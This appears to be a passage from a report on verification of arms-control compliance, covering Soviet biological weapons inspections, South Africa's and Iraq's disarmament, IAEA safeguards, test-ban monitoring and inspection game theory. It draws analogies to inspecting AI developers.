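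Pasechnik could explain what the work was for and which buildings were worth visiting, which photographs could not show. His information raised the coverage, in the sense used earlier, of any later check, because inspectors no longer had to search an entire industry. But he was a single source who had not seen most of the programme, and he could not make the Soviet government confirm what he said.

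American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, according to Leitenberg, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Documents that researchers obtained in 2006 show that he knew it did. Some of the diplomats who passed on Soviet denials also knew that they were false. According to the University of Maryland slides, Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told Alibek "I know that none of what is written here is true" when Alibek brought him a draft reply.

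### The 1991 visits

Gorbachev eventually agreed to let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes, in January 1991. The visitors chose sites that Pasechnik knew well. But Kelly notes that the two sides spent so long negotiating the terms that the Soviet authorities had time to clean up the sites and prepare their stories.

Alibek hosted the visits and describes them in his memoir. He told the bus driver not to hurry. The director of the first institute lectured for most of the morning and then served a long lunch. At Obolensk, which worked on bacteria, the visitors were told that entering some laboratories might require two weeks in quarantine. Alibek had ordered staff to disinfect the whole site beforehand, so the quarantine was unnecessary, but the visitors couldn't know that.

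The inspectors still found signs of weapons work. At Obolensk, one of them shone a flashlight into a dark room, saw dents in the walls and said someone had been setting off explosives there. His guide blamed the workmen who had fitted the door. According to Alibek, staff were supposed to admit to the explosions and explain that they were studying how germ clouds behave in order to protect soldiers. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said a machine for milling material into fine powder was for grinding salt.

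Kelly's account independently supports Alibek's on the quarantine excuse, the test chambers and the salt. The visitors were right to be suspicious, but they could not examine documents. When they asked to take samples at Koltsovo, Alibek offered to request permission and warned that it might take a long time. Biopreparat reported afterwards that the visitors had seen enough to be suspicious but could prove nothing. Because the treaty permits defensive work, the Soviet side could find a legal explanation, such as its prepared answer about protecting soldiers, for nearly anything the visitors saw.

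### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

Many people in the Soviet programme thought the Americans were cheating too. The KGB told weapons scientists so in occasional briefings but, according to the slides, never gave them any evidence. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former US weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial.

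The United States had encouraged the suspicion. The FBI and the US Army were feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, and after 1969 some of it described a secret American weapons programme that did not exist. Other officials found out and stopped the deception in 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history suggests that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty, and he noted that the Central Committee papers never mention it. Both could be true if the false reports expanded the anthrax work but were not the reason for the programme.

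In December 1991 a Soviet team of thirteen, including Alibek, inspected Fort Detrick, the Dugway test site in Utah, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and a vaccine centre in Pennsylvania. A Soviet intelligence officer had shown the team satellite photographs and pointed out a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber. The team insisted on seeing the building and found a pile of grey powder. The colonel in charge of the team's military members tasted the powder, which was road salt. At Pine Bluff another member of the team stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to confirm what it was.

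During the trip, Alibek came to believe that the Americans had stopped their weapons programme. He saw thick dust on the floors, rusty doors and an abandoned notebook dated 1973, and he learned that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet programme had about two thousand. Most of his military colleagues were not convinced. Kelly reports that the Soviet side pointed to derelict bunkers and filling lines, and to test grids that still worked, and said that the United States had a mothballed capability.

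Before the team left, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had reportedly told one member to come back with evidence of American weapons. When the team's report contained none, Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary saying that the report proved the American programme still existed. The visit persuaded at least one well-informed sceptic, but his superiors needed an American threat to justify their budgets. This was an acute case of the honest party's problem, because the United States had opened the sites that the Soviet side asked for and still couldn't show that there were no others.

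### An admission, and an agreement that stalled

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As president of Russia in 1992, he admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He banned further offensive work by decree in April, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

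The admission was strong evidence that the programme had existed, because a government has little reason to confess to one falsely, but it was much weaker evidence that the work had ended. The officials who had run the programme kept their jobs, and Leitenberg says that they had advised Yeltsin in January to continue it. After further defections, the United States and Britain said in September 1992 that the programme was still running. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, Russia's official position has contradicted the admission, holding that the Soviet Union only ever did defensive research.

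Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. He had supervised much of the work, so he could describe far more of it than Pasechnik could. Some of his claims have not held up. *Biohazard* opens with a 1988 meeting about arming long-range SS-18 missiles with anthrax, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a weapon. According to the University of Maryland slides, Alibek had not mentioned it when American officials first questioned him. A defector who is right about the main point can still be wrong about an alarming detail, so outsiders need other evidence to check each claim.

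The three governments tried to settle the matter with the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and Leitenberg says it also agreed to open the Ministry of Defence's laboratories. American and British teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk in October 1993 and January 1994, on about 24 hours' notice. At the new sites they found signs of biological work since 1975, including large-scale production in reinforced buildings and space for weapon-filling lines.

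The definition of a site also caused problems for the inspectors. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the inspectors wanted to see, but Russia treated each organisation as a separate site, so visiting one would have used up another of the agreed visits.

The agreement was reciprocal, so Russian teams also visited American and British sites. In the United States they chose two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Russia then insisted on settling definitions and rules before anyone could visit its military laboratories, and asked for access to US military medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

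### Whether inspections could have worked

From 1995 to 2001 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. In 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the negotiations, which few states had expected, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a flawed agreement would be worse than none, because it would appear to strengthen the treaty without confronting the states that were cheating. The United States instead proposed measures that included criminal laws against biological weapons, tighter control of dangerous germs, and international investigations of suspicious outbreaks (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). Such investigations might have got inspectors into Sverdlovsk in 1979,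 but they would have given them no grounds to visit a weapons institute where nobody had fallen ill.

The European Union also wanted investigators to be able to visit suspicious facilities, and Britain proposed something similar in 2002. Some delegates suspected that the United States was drawing attention away from its own undisclosed research on biological defence. Leitenberg replies that without verification a state was able to cheat on a major treaty for 18 years, and he blames the United States for ending the chance to fix this. In 2011 VERTIC, a British organisation that studies verification, was still calling verification the missing component of the ban, in a discussion published as BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*.

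Biopreparat lasted because its plants had a plausible civilian purpose and no distinctive signature, because few insiders knew enough to expose it, and because outsiders had no right of access. A protocol could have directly changed only the last of these, and access helps inspectors much less if they don't know where to go. If inspectors could visit four plants chosen at random from a list of Biopreparat's forty facilities, they would have a 78% chance of picking at least one of the dozen that did only weapons work. If the same dozen were scattered among 400 civilian plants that looked alike from outside, the chance would be about 12%. In either case, the inspectors would still have to recognise the weapons work when they saw it.

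However, the visits that did take place revealed a lot despite poor conditions, and better rules would probably have helped. Alibek had feared for months that the 1991 visitors would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA, which would have found smallpox at Koltsovo, but they brought none. Shorter notice would have left less time to clean up. Bolton's objection is strongest against a protocol with weak powers, since governments might find its clean results more reassuring than they should.

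According to the University of Maryland slides, the Politburo was discussing the programme by November 1986 because a separate treaty on chemical weapons seemed likely to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons, although the military delayed this for years. The research would continue in laboratories that could pass much more easily for civilian ones.

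## South Africa and Iraq: two states asked to prove they had stopped

The Soviet government lied when it denied that Biopreparat was making weapons. South Africa and Iraq, by contrast, had each built weapons in secret and then got rid of them, and each had to persuade outsiders that nothing was left. Inspectors accepted South Africa's account within about two years. Iraq's central claim was also true, but the United States did not believe it and invaded in March 2003.

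### South Africa's uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 90% for weapons. South Africa's pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, began making highly enriched uranium in January 1978. When the government decided in November 1989 to stop, it had six finished nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed in February 1990. By September 1991 the state arms company, Armscor, had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it.

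South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and in October it sent the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material. The declaration did not mention weapons. It didn't have to, because the treaty required South Africa to account only for the material it held on joining, not for what it had once done with it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reports that Waldo Stumpf, the head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those Iraq was then facing.

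The IAEA's member states asked it to find out whether the declaration was complete. Inspectors could check whether it was correct by weighing and analysing the stored ingots, but those measurements couldn't show whether other ingots had been removed. The exact size of the stock is still classified. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) reports an expert estimate of about 800 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The pilot plant had reportedly enriched about 400 kilograms of this to 80% or more.

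### Reconstructing fifteen years of production

*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) gives the agency's own account of the check. The team first tested whether declared production plus imports, minus what the country had used, equalled what was in store, and it did. But a state that hid some of its uranium could make the figures still balance by leaving the same amount out of its declared production.

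The team therefore calculated a separate balance for uranium-235. Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one stream to another without creating or destroying any, so over a plant's lifetime

$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Here *F* is the mass of uranium fed in, *P* is the mass of enriched product, *W* is the mass of depleted leftovers (called tails), and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. If the records show more uranium-235 going in than coming out, someone may have removed the difference as undeclared bomb material.

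The balances for the pilot plant and for a larger plant that made reactor fuel both had gaps that could mean uranium-235 was missing. The agency's public reports do not give the size of the gaps. An innocent explanation was that the plant's managers thought the tails were nearly worthless and had never measured them carefully.

Small errors in measuring the tails matter a great deal. Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 and leaves tails at 0.3%. Each kilogram of product takes about 218 kilograms of feed and leaves 217 kilograms of tails, which contain about 0.65 kilograms of uranium-235. If the operators misjudged that amount by a tenth, the material balance would be off by 65 grams for every kilogram of product. Over 400 kilograms of product, the error would be 26 kilograms, about as much as the IAEA assumes a state would need for a bomb.

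The inspectors needed a method that did not depend on the tails, so they worked out how much the pilot plant *could* have produced. Its daily operating records covered which separating units were running, how much uranium went in, and how enriched it was on the way in and out. The inspectors also had figures for electricity use from 1980 onwards and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. Production had stopped altogether between August 1979 and July 1981. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, the inspector who led this work recalls that he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own estimate. This was a good precaution because estimating the losses took some judgement, and an analyst who knows the expected answer can adjust such judgements to reach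 it.

His estimate was consistent with the declaration. To check that the records weren't forgeries, the team gave samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated them to the right years. The inspector had never doubted the records. After a while he could recognise the habits of individual record-keepers, and he didn't think anyone could fake those.

Rechecking the records also substantially reduced the pilot plant's gap. The fuel plant's gap took longer to explain. Its operating records for one period showed far more uranium-235 going to the tails store than its accounts did, and samples from the store matched the operating records. The accountants had been entering inaccurate nominal values, and correcting them removed most of the gap.

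The IAEA worded its conclusions carefully. In its *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team reported that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) called it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the pilot plant could have made. Neither conclusion rules out a hidden quantity smaller than the errors in the records. Baeckmann and colleagues acknowledge that some uncertainty remained, as it always does when a large nuclear programme is first inspected.

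### The disclosure of 1993

When de Klerk told parliament about the weapons on 24 March 1993, two IAEA inspectors were at Pelindaba, still working on the gaps. They had long suspected a weapons programme because South Africa had much more highly enriched uranium than its one research reactor needed.

The disclosure also showed that some earlier visits had missed things. In 1992 the team had followed a tip to Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert. It saw a metal building, which its hosts described as a store and workshop, took samples, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. The report was accurate but missed the site's purpose. South Africa had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests in the 1970s and then abandoned them. Baeckmann and colleagues recall that officials readily gave access to such sites but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there.

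De Klerk had also ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March, and his officials finished the job the day before the speech. Inspectors could still check a good deal:

- Records of the dismantling of the uranium parts agreed with the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts, so the team could conclude that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back.
- Log books listed the components of each completed weapon, and the identification numbers on the surviving parts matched them.
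- Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, or of how the first device was taken apart.

Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, spent about four days in a vault with a colleague cross-checking the papers, according to PNNL. South Africa also let the inspectors visit every site they asked to see, including some they had identified themselves, and gave them a standing invitation to return. The inspectors used information from other governments to confirm that they had seen every relevant site. Afterwards they took the remaining papers into the desert and burned them, because records that can prove a bomb is gone can also help someone build one.

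### Iraq destroys its weapons and the proof

Iraq started from a much worse position. It had secretly begun enriching uranium while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The enrichment took place elsewhere, and inspectors discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under international supervision.

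Iraq gave up some of its banned weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, with no inspectors present. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed its whole undeclared chemical stockpile that year. The secret destruction was real disarmament, but it also eliminated the best evidence that Iraq had disarmed.

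In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. Fearing what else he might reveal, the Iraqi government handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that it had put germs into weapons, which it had previously denied. Kamel's testimony supported Iraq's claim to have disarmed, but the documents damaged its credibility, since they showed that it had lied to inspectors for four years and that the inspectors had missed a lot. Western governments had also got their best information about Biopreparat from a defector, but they gave much less weight to Kamel's statement that the weapons no longer existed, which turned out to be the most important part of his testimony.

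UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until 27 November 2002. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during the South African check, now led the UN inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Blix told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that most of it reprinted earlier documents and that it did not seem to resolve any of the open questions.

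One of those questions was about chemical bombs. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number dropped at 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Another question was about the 8,500 litres of anthrax that Iraq said it had made and then destroyed in 1991. It had little evidence that it had made that amount and no convincing evidence that it had destroyed it.

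These gaps were similar in kind to the missing uranium-235 in South Africa. A state's remaining stockpile is what it produced minus what it used and what it destroyed. In South Africa, inspectors could estimate production from a second set of records and then measure the stock. In Iraq, they had doubts about all three quantities. By March 2003, the Iraqis were digging up an old disposal site and had found eight complete bombs and some fragments. Blix pointed out that even if the excavation showed how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, somebody would still have to establish how many it had made (Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*).

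Blix said the lists of unresolved issues left open whether Iraq still had banned weapons. Iraqi officials wanted the benefit of the doubt, but he replied that "Presumptions do not solve the problem."

### How honest behaviour came to look guilty

Some of what Iraq did in those months was suspicious. When it resubmitted an old document, it left out a table of imported growth medium and renumbered the pages. The medium was enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Inspectors also found some 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. By 7 March they had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. But the refusals were weak evidence that Iraq had weapons, because a scientist who was afraid of Saddam Hussein would have had good reason to refuse either way.

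In other cases, an attempt to comply looked like cheating. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the United Nations an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove any mention of nerve agents. Powell presented this as concealment. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study found that the Americans had misread an effort to clear out traces of the old programmes. Iraq might have given the same order if it had still had nerve agents.

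South African officials had also been evasive about two sites, and the country had destroyed most of its weapons documents just before admitting that it had built any weapons. But the inspectors already had thousands of trusted production records, and they could explain the destruction as a way to keep bomb designs from spreading. Nobody had comparable records for Iraq's anthrax, so the missing documents looked like part of a pattern. According to Time's summary of the CIA's 2006 review of its own mistake, the agency believed Saddam Hussein was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about it before.

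### What a clean search was worth by March 2003

A search that finds nothing lowers suspicion, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld liked to repeat, is wrong as a general rule. How much suspicion of Iraq should have fallen depends on how much the search covered and how likely it was to detect weapons where it looked, both of which were very different for nuclear and biological weapons.

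The nuclear search was the stronger of the two. By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. It had checked buildings that satellite images showed were new or rebuilt since 1998, sampled the air at key locations, and driven radiation detectors over about 2,000 kilometres in three weeks. A revived programme would have needed uranium, specialised imports and a sizeable plant, so it would have been hard to hide completely from these checks.

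The IAEA also investigated the specific accusations and reported its findings in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. American officials had argued that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enrichment centrifuges. Design documents, purchase records and committee minutes supported Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. The agency found that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. In January he had told the Security Council that, if Iraq cooperated, a few more months should be enough to provide "credible assurance" that it had no such programme (UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003)).

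A search that found no chemical or biological weapons was weaker evidence that Iraq had none, because a few thousand litres of anthrax could fit in an ordinary building or a few trucks, and the inspectors could not search every one. According to the United Nations, Blix's teams had made more than 400 unannounced inspections at about 300 sites by mid-February and saw no convincing sign that Iraq had known they were coming. They found a few empty chemical warheads, but no mobile germ laboratories or underground factories. The suspicious vehicles they examined included mobile food-testing laboratories. Blix told the council that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

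So by March 2003 the clean results should have greatly lowered suspicion of a nuclear programme and somewhat lowered suspicion of leftover chemical or biological weapons. They were better evidence against large-scale new production, which needs factories, than against a small stock left over from before 1991.

How far they should have lowered it overall depends on the starting point. Under the formula used earlier, someone who began 90% sure of a breach would still be about 75% sure after five clean checks with 80% coverage and 30% sensitivity, and about 88% sure if coverage were only 20%. An official who started at 90% could therefore update correctly on each inspection report and still expect to find weapons. The mistake was the initial estimate, which the inspections had not yet run long enough to correct.

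On 7 March Blix said that resolving the main remaining questions would take months. The United Nations withdrew its staff on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

### What the invasion established

The Iraq Survey Group had nearly unlimited access to an occupied country for eighteen months, and it could interrogate Saddam Hussein and his senior officials. Its head, Charles Duelfer, reported in 2004 that Iraq had had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began. But he told the Senate that he could not "definitively answer some questions about possible retained stocks", though he judged that there were none (RFE/RL). His conclusion was still a judgement about probability, but a much firmer one than Blix could have offered.

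The group also found breaches that earlier inspections had missed. The Independent reported that Iraqi intelligence had kept undeclared laboratories from 1991 to 2003 to work on chemicals and poisons, mainly for its own operations, though the group found no evidence that scientists were producing chemical or biological weapons there. UN inspectors had already established that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq had begun destroying these missiles in March. Iraq's critics therefore had real violations to cite, even though it had told the truth about its stockpiles.

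The WMD Commission, the official US inquiry into the failure, found no sign that the intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence. It concluded that they had reported what they believed and were "simply wrong".

### Why inspectors could clear one state and not the other

Records made the most difference to what inspectors could conclude. South Africa had kept them partly by luck. Its type of IAEA agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years. If the Atomic Energy Corporation had kept only what was required, its papers would have gone back only to 1986, and the first eight or so years of weapons-uranium production would have been nearly impossible to check. Records also helped Iraq account for its aluminium tubes. Its history of lying was the same for the tubes as for the anthrax, but it had design papers and committee minutes for the tubes, and the IAEA largely accepted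 its account of them.

Cooperation also mattered, though it did not require complete candour, since South Africa was evasive until 1993. Its officials did explain how the plant worked, and the inspector who reconstructed the plant's output thought he would have had no chance without their help. In 2002 and 2003, Iraq gave inspectors access to sites fairly promptly but was slower to provide people and documents that could explain what they found there.

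The two governments also had different reasons for wanting to be believed. South Africa had chosen to disarm and wanted the world to know that all the uranium was accounted for. Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted, but the Iraq Survey Group found that his weapons policy was mainly about Iran, and that he thought chemical weapons had helped save his regime in the earlier war. He may well have hesitated to prove to Iran that he no longer had any. This would explain some of Iraq's reluctance, although fear of exposing the smaller breaches could also explain it.

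Finally, a mistake about South Africa seemed less dangerous. Its uranium was in a store that inspectors could keep visiting, and no government was considering war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration thought that wrongly clearing Iraq could be catastrophic. Suppose a government believes that overlooking a real arsenal would be 20 times as bad as fighting a needless war. It would prefer war whenever it put the chance of an arsenal above one in 21, or about 5%. If it initially put the chance at 20%, no number of clean checks with 80% coverage could bring its estimate below that threshold.

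But this calculation assumes that the only alternative to war was to trust Iraq. ElBaradei and Blix both proposed keeping inspectors in the country indefinitely, even after verifying disarmament, to raise the alarm if a programme restarted. Iraq might still have had some old anthrax or nerve agent, but building anything new without being caught would have been much harder. By Time's count, the war killed 4,486 American troops, 318 from allied countries and many thousands of Iraqis.

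## Nuclear safeguards: how soon a breach must be found

Inspectors who stay in a country to raise the alarm, as ElBaradei and Blix proposed for Iraq, have to decide how often to inspect. For nuclear material, the IAEA bases this on how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. According to its glossary, safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, are meant to deter states through "the risk of early detection", and the agency can provide credible but not absolute assurance.

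### Setting the deadline

The calculation starts with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The IAEA then estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the state already has all the plants it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out transport and final assembly.

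The agency derives its timeliness goals from these times. Each goal is the longest the agency wants to go without detecting that a significant quantity is missing. The first two figures in the table come from the current IAEA glossary, and the goals come from the 2001 edition, which lists them by material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
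| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are fairly loose for the most dangerous material. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the bomb parts ready about three weeks before the next one. Even discovery on the last day of the conversion time would be too late for other governments to respond. There is some slack, because the goals pessimistically assume that a state has everything else ready, and few would.

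The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* also disputes the quantities, arguing that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If so, a state could take enough plutonium for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

A similar table for AI would start from the time between a breach and the harm it does. An unfinished pretraining run is a bit like low-enriched uranium, because the developer still has weeks or months of work left. Finished weights are more like metal, because the developer could use them within days. Forbidden internal use of an existing model has almost no conversion time, because the developer benefits from the first day.

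### Iran, where the deadline has long passed

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten significant quantities. The uranium was in a gaseous compound, which would take one to three weeks to convert into metal for a bomb, according to the table. In July the agency reminded Iran that its goal was to detect a breach involving such material within one month and that a check was already overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

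By 19 November 2026, Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for 17 months, against a goal of one month (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In June the IAEA told its board that it could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The only declared site inspectors had seen in the period was the Bushehr power plant, where they had just made their regular quarterly visit. They have never visited the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. In November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about that plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

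The lack of access does not in itself prove that Iran has diverted anything. Iran argued in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable, and further strikes followed that month. The agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels where Iran had stored the uranium, but couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing.

Some missed checks cannot be made up later. Inspectors use cameras and seals to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what has happened since they last counted. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment installed under its 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran was making. If Iran readmits inspectors, they can weigh the uranium they find, but they will have no footage of the workshops. In South Africa, inspectors could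 reconstruct years of production only because the operators had kept good records.

### What the Additional Protocol added

A timeliness goal works only for material the inspectors know about, and Iraq's undeclared programme showed how much they could miss. During routine inspections under the basic agreement, inspectors can see only agreed points at declared sites and the related records.

The Additional Protocol requires a state to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, the buildings at its nuclear sites, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also ask for "complementary access" to places where they suspect undeclared work or want to rule it out. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. They can examine records and wipe surfaces for traces that nuclear material may have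 left behind.

The state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial or military secrets, for instance by keeping some equipment out of view. It must still let the inspectors do enough to answer their question. The protocol also bars the agency from checking every declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors have to choose where to go.

For a state with the protocol in force, the agency looks for three things:

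- signs that the state has diverted declared material;
- signs of undeclared production at declared sites;
- signs of undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

If the International Atomic Energy Agency finds "no indication" of a breach that would cause concern, it can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state "remains in peaceful activities".

The agency infers this from having found nothing, so the conclusion is only as good as the coverage of its checks, which the extra access widens. The agency reviews each conclusion annually. In 2026 the EU reported that 75 states had the broader conclusion, the same number as for 2024, and that 63 more were still under evaluation. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the agency says it can't credibly assure anyone that Iran has no undeclared material until Iran resumes applying it.

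States also benefit from the broader conclusion because the agency may then set longer timeliness goals and inspect some plants less. Detecting a theft from a declared site quickly matters less once the agency has reason to think that there is no secret plant to process the stolen material.

### The test ban, where a breach gives itself away

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. This is also a promise not to do something, but checking it does not require a list of sites, because an explosion shakes the ground wherever it happens. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, reports in *The International Monitoring System* that its complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and that about 90% of these facilities are running.

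The design combines several kinds of signal. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which record vibrations in the earth, and 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 91 detect underwater sound or test the air for radioactive material. Seismic readings show where and when an explosion happened and how large it was. Detecting radioactive gases such as xenon can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

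The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017. Thirteen primary seismic stations registered the 2006 test and 23 registered the 2009 test, including one in Texas, according to Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK’s Announced Test*. More than 100 monitoring facilities registered the last and largest test. The network has been less dependable at confirming that a test was nuclear. Xenon was detected in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, after the 2006 test (Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*), and in Japan and Russia after the 2013 test. But gas escapes only if the underground cavity leaks or collapses, and analysts must then rule out other sources, as Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs, But the Entire Global Nuclear Monitoring System* (2017) explains.

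This is an impressive record, but North Korea announced these tests, and a state that wanted to hide a test would presumably make it much smaller. Inspectors also can't yet visit a suspicious site, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the states that must ratify it first have not done so.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a nuclear test is a general release. Breaches of the test ban can only be discovered too late to stop them, since the explosion is over before anyone can respond. North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, tested five more times after the treaty's monitoring network detected its first test, which shows that near-certain detection does not deter a government willing to accept the consequences.

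### Choosing when to look

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that studies how to time inspections when breaches are hard to notice between visits. An inspector with a limited number of visits chooses when to look, and the inspected party chooses whether and when to cheat. If the visits always fall on the first of the month, the party can start a two-week breach on the second and finish before the next visit. If the inspector picks dates at random, a breach started on any date could be caught.

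*Timely inspection and deterrence* treats a breach as deterred when the party expects to gain less from cheating than from behaving legally. Suppose an undetected breach is worth *g*, being caught costs *L*, and the chance of being caught is *q*. Honesty then pays if

$$qL > (1-q)g$$

A party that stands to lose four times what it could gain is therefore deterred by any chance of detection above 20%.

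The inspector usually does better by announcing its strategy and committing to it. In von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* (2016), the inspector commits to a random schedule, and the other side behaves legally as long as inspections remain. Without the commitment, the other side would cheat some of the time. The inspector should therefore publish the odds of a visit but keep the dates secret. It should also avoid a yearly quota of visits that the other side can count, because the other side can cheat freely once it knows the year's last visit is over.

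The IAEA uses the same idea at some fuel plants. Operators regularly send their production figures to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at random on short notice to compare the figures with what they find on site. Operators therefore have to commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them.

### How likely random visits are to catch a breach

Suppose inspectors visit an AI developer at random, on average once every 30 days, and each visit has a 50% chance of detecting a breach that is under way. (The IAEA also uses 50% as its medium level when it decides how many items to sample.) Visits that would detect the breach then come every 60 days on average. If a visit is equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was, a breach lasting *T* days has a chance of e^(−*T*/60) of escaping them all. The chance of catching it before it ends is

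$$1-e^{-T/60}$$

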